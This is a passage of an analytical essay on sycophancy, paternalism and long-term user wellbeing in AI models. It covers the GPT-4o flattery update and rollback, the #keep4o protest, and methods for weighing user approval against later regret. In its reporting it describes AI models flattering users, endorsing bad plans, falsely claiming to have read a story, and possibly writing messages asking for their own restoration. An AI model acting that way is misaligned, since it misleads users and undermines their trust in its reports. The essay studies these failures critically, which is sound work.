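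The assistant can check some facts about these users' situations but not others. The cook's plan includes the kitchen's capacity, so the assistant can check the calculation, but it can't tell whether the town wants another café. It knows about the student's boyfriend only from what she says, and it can't check whether the driver still goes to choir on Thursdays.

An invented example shows how often a reasonable guess would be wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for a break-up script will regret using it. The assistant correctly flags 80 of them, but it also flags 180 of the 900 who won't regret it. Only 31% of the 260 people it flags would have regretted the message. Asking all 260 a question would take a few seconds from the 180 who wouldn't have regretted it, while refusing them all would deny those 180 a script that would have served them well.

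Going against what a user wants is easier to justify when it respects them more than going along would. An assistant that answers the cook honestly treats them as someone who can hear bad news and decide what to do about it. For the student, it matters whether she has already decided. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT should respond to "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and weighing pros and cons rather than giving an answer. That suits someone who is unsure, but the student has made up her mind, and an assistant that reopens the question treats her decision as provisional until the assistant is satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* warns that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs.

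If the assistant cuts the driver's evenings short so that he'll look for friends, it shows him little respect and could leave him alone for longer. It could instead ask whether he would like help finding company nearby, which gives him another option without changing his evening.

### Which departures are paternalistic

Complaints about paternalistic assistants often treat several different acts as one.

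| Act | Example | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to flatter | Leaving out praise the café plan hasn't earned | No, it is only honest |
| Volunteering a doubt | Mentioning the kitchen's capacity unasked | No, unless the assistant keeps pressing after the cook has heard it |
| Asking a question | Asking the student what she wants him to understand | No, if she can skip it and still get her draft |
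| Steering unnoticed | Making her message vague so that the couple might stay together | Yes, and it is deceptive |
| Refusing | Ending the driver's chat after an hour for his own good | Yes, though he can see it and object |

Flattery can itself be paternalistic. An assistant that hides the capacity problem to protect the cook's feelings has decided for him that he can't cope with it. But if he has signed the lease, knows the risks and asks for a pep talk before opening day, encouraging him isn't deceptive, because he knows what he's getting. Refusing for his own good would be paternalistic.

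The reason for a refusal matters too. An assistant that won't write a threat to the boyfriend is protecting him, so the refusal isn't paternalistic towards the student.

Steering is worse than open refusal in one respect, because the student can't dispute a choice she doesn't know the assistant has made. One way to recognise steering is to ask whether the method would still work if the assistant announced it. A warning about the kitchen would still work, but a companion gradually becoming duller to get the driver to go out more probably wouldn't. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a reminder during long sessions that suggests a break and includes a button to keep chatting. The reminder is meant to influence people, but they can see and dismiss it.

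### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call reminders like this *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without forbidding the others. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the adviser. *Misconceptions about nudges* adds that labels, warnings and reminders strengthen people's capacity to choose. It also defends nudges that don't teach anything, such as the layout of a cafeteria, because people remain free to choose otherwise.

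The economist Sugden (2016) objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the phrase. One covers a wide range of choices but no longer rules out paternalism. The other covers only people who really do want to make the choice they're being nudged towards, and there are far fewer of them. A developer could also switch between the two readings with the driver. "He would judge himself better off with more friends" might be based on something he has said, or on the developer's idea of what he would say if he were thinking clearly.

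Sunstein replies in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people have a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge helps them satisfy it. The cook is an example, since he wants a viable café but is mistaken about how to get one. In the second, people have a self-control problem and would welcome help with it, as the driver might if he had been trying to get to bed earlier. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't settle what to do in these cases.

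Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sugden's answer, which describes a patient, Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him, so any nudge that changes his decision passes if the test is his later satisfaction. The driver could likewise end up content with either the assistant's company or a choir, and his contentment wouldn't show which the assistant should have encouraged.

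A deeper objection concerns the preferences that advisers are trying to find. Economists used to assume that people's preferences are stable across contexts, but experiments showed that they often aren't. Many economists responded by treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would emerge if someone could clear the errors away.

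There may be no such agent. Suppose a diner takes whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit. He hasn't made a mistake in reasoning either time, so correcting his reasoning doesn't reveal which he "really" prefers. The driver may similarly be content with the assistant on evenings when nobody rings and eager for company on evenings when somebody does.

The objection matters much less for the cook, because the assistant can point out that 150 is more than 60 without a theory of his inner self. It also gives limited support to a developer who wants to follow present wishes. If context shapes preferences this much, it shapes the wish for reassurance at eleven at night too. When a user has no settled preference, the assistant can say what it knows and ask, but it can't justify overriding them by claiming to know what they truly want.

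### Asking for candour in advance

A user can supply the missing judgement beforehand. The cook might write in his settings, "If I ask you to tell me a plan is fine, check the numbers first." Like Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he heard the Sirens, the cook has foreseen a particular temptation and said how he wants it handled.

A user who asks an assistant for candour limits his later choices only slightly. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food because she wanted it to stop her. The cook asked only to be told something, and he can still open the café after hearing it. If he was wrong to ask, he will have read a paragraph he didn't want to read.

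He could still cancel the setting the moment it became unpleasant, which is when he had wanted it to stay on. A developer could let users choose a delay, so that switching candour off takes effect the next morning. But then someone who has just had terrible news might face a night of bluntness they can't turn off. A gentler rule would have the assistant remind the user of the setting and ask whether they want it tonight, leaving the decision to them.

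Tone settings only partly serve this purpose. OpenAI (2026) describes styles such as Friendly and controls for warmth and enthusiasm in its notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. A user can ask for less enthusiasm and still get an inflated opinion of her business plan in a flatter tone. To get candour, she has to say what she wants the assistant to tell her and when.

### The opt-in wellbeing mode

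Anderson and colleagues propose a product based on this kind of prior agreement. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant. As a concierge, it would write the student's message. As a collaborator, it might first ask what she wants to say and then draft it with her. As a coach, it could tell her that the draft blames her boyfriend for things she had earlier called her own fault.

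When the assistant pushes back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. The assistant would start with a nudge, move to a direct challenge, and suggest outside help when the stakes are higher. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant in this mode to watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role.

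They answer four objections.

One argument for keeping ordinary preference training is that people may abandon an assistant that moralises. This objection is much weaker because the new mode would be optional, but people who never change their settings would still have an assistant trained to please them.

Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on and too private to collect. They reply that developers already train on engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. That is a good criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that the new measures would be accurate enough. A mode with "wellbeing" in its name that relies on a poor measure could do more harm than an ordinary mode, because users would have more reason to trust it.

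The charge of paternalism gets the fullest answer, which is that users choose the role, see the reasons and can reverse the choice. This works well for open disagreement but less well for what the assistant emphasises or leaves out, because users can't overrule a choice they haven't noticed. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and menu wording can still steer people, and they want someone to audit these too.

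The last objection is that a developer could get the same result with menus and instructions, without changing the training. They answer that a model trained for immediate approval will still tend to act against such instructions. That is plausible, but they don't compare the two approaches, and instructions are so much cheaper than changing the training that it would be sensible to test them first.

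Another problem with opting in is that the people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask for it. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users would benefit from a coaching mode. If 5% of them choose it, and 10% of the other 9,000 do, the mode has 950 users, but only 50 of them are among the 1,000 it would help. To judge the mode fairly, the developer would also have to invite a random half of users to try it and compare the two halves.

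There are ways to reach more of the 1,000, but each has a drawback. The assistant could ask everyone to pick a role when a conversation turns personal, which would irritate people who just want to talk. It could offer the coach to anyone who keeps asking for reassurance, but that would mean monitoring people without their consent. Or the developer could make coaching the default, which would reach nearly everyone but override the wishes of many.

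An ordinary assistant can decline to flatter users and can mention a serious flaw in a plan once without asking them to opt in, because neither is paternalistic. The developer needs users' consent for more intrusive behavior: repeatedly challenging them, paying attention to patterns over weeks, and asking about how they are living.

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, changing the assistant's manner without asking them. Thousands protested, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

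For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, written between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 gave a clear reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and a post could be counted under two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style or quality of its replies | 31% |
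| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Some complaints were about quality as much as warmth. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't. Others felt the loss personally. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

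Many also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. One post compared the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were hardly more likely to express grief or attachment. Some protesters might therefore have accepted a new default if they could have kept the old model.

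Neither study shows what most users thought. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Protecting people from themselves was also not the only reason for the replacement. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, though Wu notes that the company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement over GPT-4o.

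The protesters' statements are better evidence than a thumbs-up, because many of these people had used GPT-4o for months and were describing its place in their lives. But the model may have shaped their preference for it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking him to bring it back, though another user disputed this (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

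Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people depended on in their work. He said OpenAI would generally treat adults like adults, which would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He was more worried about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are nudged, without realizing it, away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's standard and has the same difficulty. The protesters had said what they wanted, and Altman didn't explain how OpenAI would know when someone really wanted something else.

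In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This overrode an explicit choice when it mattered most to some of these users, although OpenAI had announced the policy in general terms earlier that month. The company had a serious reason, having said in August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The switch is much easier to defend for users who show such signs than for someone who is merely sad.

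Users can want warmth without wanting flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, taking people's side affected their judgement, but a warmer tone made no clear difference. A developer could therefore give the protesters much of what they asked for in an assistant that still declines to endorse a bad plan, though it may be difficult to train for warmth without also training for flattery. *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) cites research from the Oxford Internet Institute in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable.

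OpenAI did give users more control over tone, including warmth, in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it says the protesters' feedback directly shaped. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got fifteen days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty, according to VentureBeat. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

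The company pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the more than 800 million weekly users that *Who's in Charge?* cites, it is over 800,000 people. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) also notes that only paying subscribers could select a model, so the figure understates how many users would have chosen GPT-4o.

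## Setting a target, testing it and revising it

Just over three months before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it withdrew an update to the model because the update flattered users. The company had released the update despite having a published rule against flattery, running several kinds of test and trying the update on real users. Following one rule from its wording to its effect on users shows where such a process can fail.

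### From a written rule to a release

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to stop giving unfounded comfort to the user who keeps asking for reassurance. The developer first needs a written rule. "Don't be sycophantic" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether a reply follows it. A more usable rule would be to acknowledge how the user feels but not endorse a belief that the user's own account contradicts.

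OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a similar standard for the company's published rules. The rules should let one person write an answer that a second person would recognise as clearly allowed or clearly not allowed. OpenAI adds short examples near the difficult boundaries. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer starts with regulation and competition, while the unacceptable one makes the user address the ethics first.

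The developer then turns the rule into training material. This should include conversations in which the other person has been late once and others in which they have cancelled dinner for ten weeks, so that the assistant learns when comfort is justified instead of just becoming less comforting. A *grader*, usually another language model with written instructions, scores the assistant's answers against the rule, and the score becomes one of the rewards in training.

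Before any users see the new version, the developer tests it on a fixed set of conversations. These should differ from the training conversations, and a different grader should score them, because an assistant can learn to suit the particular grader used in training. Suppose the old version endorsed an unsupported belief in 40 of 100 test conversations and the new one does so in 12. The developer also has to count how often the new version withholds justified comfort, because an assistant that never comforted anyone would get a perfect score on the first count.

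If the results are good, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test. After the release, the developer asks some users weeks later how things turned out and revises whatever failed. The rule may have been wrong, the grader may have misapplied it, or the assistant may have learned it only for conversations like those in training. OpenAI treats trained behaviour that contradicts its rules as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the rules.

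Changing the rules makes it harder to compare models over time. In March 2026, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of its rules as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models follow the rules better, but a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules it wrote later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, first published in May 2024, and Anthropic's are in Claude's constitution. Both companies reject flattery and engagement for its own sake.

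| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Avoid it by default, and don't tell white lies that amount to it | Avoid it, as part of caring about the user's wellbeing |
| Reliance | Support people's ties to others, and don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |
| Engagement | Aim for the user's benefit, not revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them | Be engaging only as a trusted friend who cares about us is |
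| Revision | Any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve them, drawing on public feedback | Anthropic revises the text and has consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models |

The two approaches to reliance would need different tests. OpenAI's rule concerns what the assistant encourages, which a grader can often see in a transcript. Anthropic's rule depends on what the user would think after reflection, so a grader has to guess. But Anthropic's rule handles more cases sensibly. A blind user who relies on an assistant to read her mail would endorse that reliance, while a student who relies on one to write code and never learns to program might not.

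The companies also differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two levels, which include its rules against helping with catastrophic harm. Instructions from businesses that build on the model come next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

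OpenAI treats tone as a guideline, so the assistant may joke with a user who jokes around. Only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, because OpenAI doesn't want them to change with the mood of a conversation. The company also doesn't want the assistant to pursue the good of humanity on its own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

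Anthropic expects Claude to apply the reasons in its constitution to cases the text doesn't cover. This may work better for the user who is still seeking reassurance in the tenth week, since no rule about individual replies describes her problem. It also makes the assistant's behaviour harder to predict and gives her fewer specific rules to cite if she thinks it has overstepped.

OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and revises that description often. The revision of 18 August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance is directly relevant when a user has decided that the other person is just busy.

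According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about 1,000 members of the public reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, and OpenAI made some changes as a result. Such reviewers aren't looking for comfort, so they may judge a flattering reply more soberly than the person who receives it. But they don't know what happened to that person afterwards, and a group of 1,000 may include very few people who depend heavily on an assistant.

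Neither company states in its published rules how much user approval it would give up to prevent one case of regret. The people who build the rewards and decide on releases have to settle that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites this update as an example of the gap between those rules and a model's behavior. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company trained the update.

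The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a plain reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal, then:

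plain reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The plain reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as w, the effective weight on what users like, is below one-third. Suppose w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.15. Any one or two of the changes leave the plain reply ahead, but all three together raise w to 0.45, and training then favours flattery. A developer that tested each change separately would have approved all three.

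OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account of the A/B test, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company.

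The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, though that would be a failure of the process.

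OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. OpenAI's decision was harder than that suggests, because a rule that a few employees' taste always overrides the preferences of thousands of users would let the company impose its own idea of a good personality. But the testers' complaint was specific enough to check. OpenAI could have delayed the release, run both versions on a few hundred conversations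 containing weak plans or doubtful beliefs, and counted how often each version endorsed them.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to change how it used feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", to give users more control over the assistant's personality, and to explore democratic input on its defaults.

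In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI set out changes to its release process. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes would probably have stopped HH's release. But OpenAI didn't explain in the post how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and a sycophancy test checks replies without measuring how users fared.

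The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test that uses GG as its baseline can show whether HH flatters people more than GG does, but not whether GG already flatters them too much.

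Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Cases that journalists find can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, or which version of the model contributed. But they show that a developer should look for severe harm as well as changes in averages.

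GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

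### Choosing between three versions

Suppose a developer already has the data it needs. It has tested three versions of its assistant, asked users at the time whether they approved of the answers, and asked the same users six months later whether they regretted relying on them.

| Version | Approval | Later regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% |
| B | 74% | 28% |
| C | 66% | 14% |

No version is best on both measures. One way to choose is to subtract regret from approval after multiplying it by a weight, λ:

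score = approval − λ × regret

The weight λ is the number of points of approval the developer would give up to avoid one point of regret. Version B has 4 more points of approval than A and 8 more points of regret, so A and B tie when λ is 4/8, or 0.5. Version C has 4 fewer points of approval than A and 6 fewer points of regret, so A and C tie when λ is 4/6, or about 0.67.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best |
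|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65 | 67 | 62.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 58 | 57.2 | 57.6 | A |
| 1 | 50 | 46 | 52 | C |

B scores highest when λ is below 0.5, A when it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and C when it is higher. More data would make the percentages more precise, but it couldn't determine which λ the developer should use. Two developers could agree on every figure in the first table and still choose different versions, because one thinks an extra case of regret is as bad as an extra thumbs-up is good, and the other thinks it is only a quarter as bad.

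The developer could ask users what the weight should be. It might tell them that, out of every 100 people, B would please four more than A but leave eight more with regrets, and ask which they prefer. That is a sensible question for public consultation, but someone still has to decide whether to ask users or the wider public, and whether answers from people who have had such regrets should count for more.

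Another approach is to set a ceiling on regret and choose the most popular version that stays within it. A ceiling of 20% rules out B and selects A, while a ceiling of 15% selects C. This suits a developer who thinks no amount of extra approval can justify regret above some level, but the data don't determine the ceiling, just as they don't determine λ.

A developer that sets a ceiling also needs a rule for uncertainty. If 1,000 users of each version answered the follow-up, A's figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so its true regret rate could be above 22%. A cautious developer might require the top of the range to be under the ceiling. With a ceiling of 20%, it would then choose C. With a ceiling of 15%, C would fail too, because its range reaches about 16%, and the developer would have to keep its current version or collect more answers.

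The averages omit details that might change the choice. A's 20% regret rate could combine 10% for everyday requests, which make up four-fifths of the total, with 60% for personal advice. A developer that set a separate ceiling for personal advice would then reject A. A wasted afternoon and a ruined friendship also each count as one regret.

A low λ is defensible. Users had their own reasons for approving of B, and many who later regret an answer may still want an assistant that gives answers like it. If the developer published the regret figures and let users choose between B and C, some informed users would pick B. That choice doesn't help users who never see the figures, so the developer would still need a λ or a ceiling to choose the default.

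### Outcomes that arrive after the next release

In practice, the developer wouldn't have the regret figures when it needed them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If users need six months to find out whether advice was good, the developer will have released two more versions by then. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence on long-term effects generally arrives after the model is finished and rarely influences how developers train or test the next one.

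A long-running comparison group reduces this problem. The developer randomly assigns a small share of users to stay on one version for six months or a year while everyone else gets each new release, then compares how the two groups are doing. The results come too late to guide any single release, but they show whether the combined updates have left people better or worse off.

With such a group, the developer can also detect the combined effect of changes too small to see one at a time. Suppose each of ten releases raises regret by one point, from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first one-point rise, the developer would need about 25,600 answers from each group. After ten releases, about 290 from each would be enough to detect the full rise. A/B tests that compare each version only with the one before it could miss the whole rise. GPT-4o may have drifted in this way, since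 both its March and April updates turned out to be too flattering.

People kept on an old version miss improvements, including safety improvements, so the developer needs a rule for ending the comparison early if the newer version proves clearly safer. The developer has to keep running a model it would otherwise retire. Some users will learn that others have a newer version and leave, and those who stay may grow attached to theirs, as many did to GPT-4o. It is also hard to keep everything else constant, because features such as memory change even when the model doesn't.

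A cheaper check is to keep the test conversations constant instead of the users. Anderson and colleagues want developers to rerun the same wellbeing tests after each major update and publish whether the assistant has become more affirming or more withholding. This compares every version with a fixed standard, so it could have shown that GG was already too flattering. The tests measure only what the assistant writes, so developers still need to study real users to find out whether the difference matters to their lives.

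### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

A *surrogate measure* is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors showed how to combine several of them into a "surrogate index", the long-term outcome predicted from the short-term measures. They tested it on a job-training programme in California and could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from people's employment in the first year and a half.

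For an assistant, the developer would first use old data to learn how early signs relate to later regret. Suppose it has one early sign, whether people are still glad of the advice after two weeks. With earlier versions, 10% of those who were still glad regretted the advice at six months, compared with 50% of the others. If 75% of A's users are still glad at two weeks, the predicted regret is:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

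The developer can make the same calculation for B and C without waiting six months.

| Version | Still glad at two weeks | Predicted regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 85% | 16% | 28% |
| C | 90% | 14% | 14% |

The prediction is right for A and C and badly wrong for B. If the developer capped regret at 20%, it would release B, which has the highest approval and a predicted regret of 16%.

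The method works only if the version affects the long-term outcome entirely through the early signs. Once the developer knows whether a user was glad at two weeks, learning which version the user had should not improve the prediction. Version B breaks this assumption because it is good at convincing people that their plans are going well. Its users are still glad at two weeks because they haven't yet found out otherwise, and 24% of those glad users have regrets at six months, compared with the usual 10%.

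Early signs also have to relate to later outcomes in the same way for the new users as for the old ones. If the assistant has since become popular with teenagers, data from office workers may not apply to them.

Adding more early signs helps because a version then has fewer ways to affect people without changing any of the signs. The developer might also ask whether users have acted on the advice or talked to anyone else about it, and whether the facts they relied on were correct. That last question might have revealed the problem with B. When the six-month answers arrive, the developer can compare them with its predictions and stop using any index that predicted them wrongly.

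Optimising the index can make it inaccurate, even if it was accurate at first. The developer learned the link between gladness and regret from versions not trained to produce gladness at two weeks. If the developer starts rewarding that gladness, training will favour anything that raises it, including keeping people hopeful until the survey is over. Liang and colleagues' experiment with shoppers suggests that immediate ratings have the same problem.

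Using the index to choose between three finished versions is less risky than training on it, because with so few candidates, one is unlikely to score well just because of the index's flaws. The risk grows if the developer tests hundreds of candidates, or uses the same index to pick the winner at every release for years. A long-running comparison group is the natural safeguard, since it lets the developer measure the real outcome without having to train on it.

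Developers of recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, have dealt with this problem the longest. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms first optimised for clicks, views and likes, then realised that these often diverged from what served users over time and began to optimise for "long-term value". The platforms mostly measured that value by whether people kept using them. Measuring retention avoids some errors, because a user who feels cheated by clickbait may leave. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people can keep returning to a product that gives them almost no benefit. Some platforms have tried asking users about their wellbeing, but Denton and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

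OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction could fail in the same way if the company measures satisfaction by whether people are still using ChatGPT months later. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but HH also did well on daily returns.

### Revenue and law

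A developer's finances influence its choice of target. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when a user would be better off with less. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription has less reason to prolong each session, but it still has a reason to avoid any reply that might make someone cancel.

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

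This doesn't contradict OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than revenue, because people may use an assistant more when it gets better. Colder replies can also be a defect, as many GPT-4o protesters argued. But the commitment covers how OpenAI trains its responses, while the usage goal may influence which version it releases. In the example with three versions, a team under pressure to raise usage would have a reason to prefer B. If it set λ after seeing the results, it could pick 0.4 and present the choice as principled. Setting λ or the ceiling before the A/B test, and publishing it, would make that harder.

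Commercial pressure sometimes discourages flattery. Users who noticed HH's flattery embarrassed OpenAI within two days, and the company now faces lawsuits over deaths. But these consequences mostly follow visible harms. A user who slowly loses touch with her friends is unlikely to complain to the developer or sue it.

Laws can set part of the target regardless of what users or shareholders want. China's interim measures for AI services that imitate people set emotional boundaries and call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social interaction, according to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom humanlike agents as the rules' start date of 15 July 2026 approached.

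A provider covered by these rules can't excuse overdependence by showing that users approve of its assistant more. In terms of the three versions, the rules therefore work more like a ceiling than a λ, but they leave providers and regulators to decide how much dependence is too much. The retired bus driver might be overdependent on his evening conversations, or they might be the best company available to him. A provider that fears a penalty could cut him off without finding out which, and it would never have to answer for making his evenings lonelier.

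Most other laws in this area require less. According to Help Net Security, they rely largely on telling users that they are talking to a machine. Such notices are cheap and leave people free to choose, but in the work by Cheng and colleagues, a label didn't protect people from flattery. Rules that go further need a way to measure effects that build up over weeks, which current safety benchmarks don't provide. A regulator could require large providers to run long-term comparison groups and report the results, which would produce those measurements without dictating how an assistant should talk.
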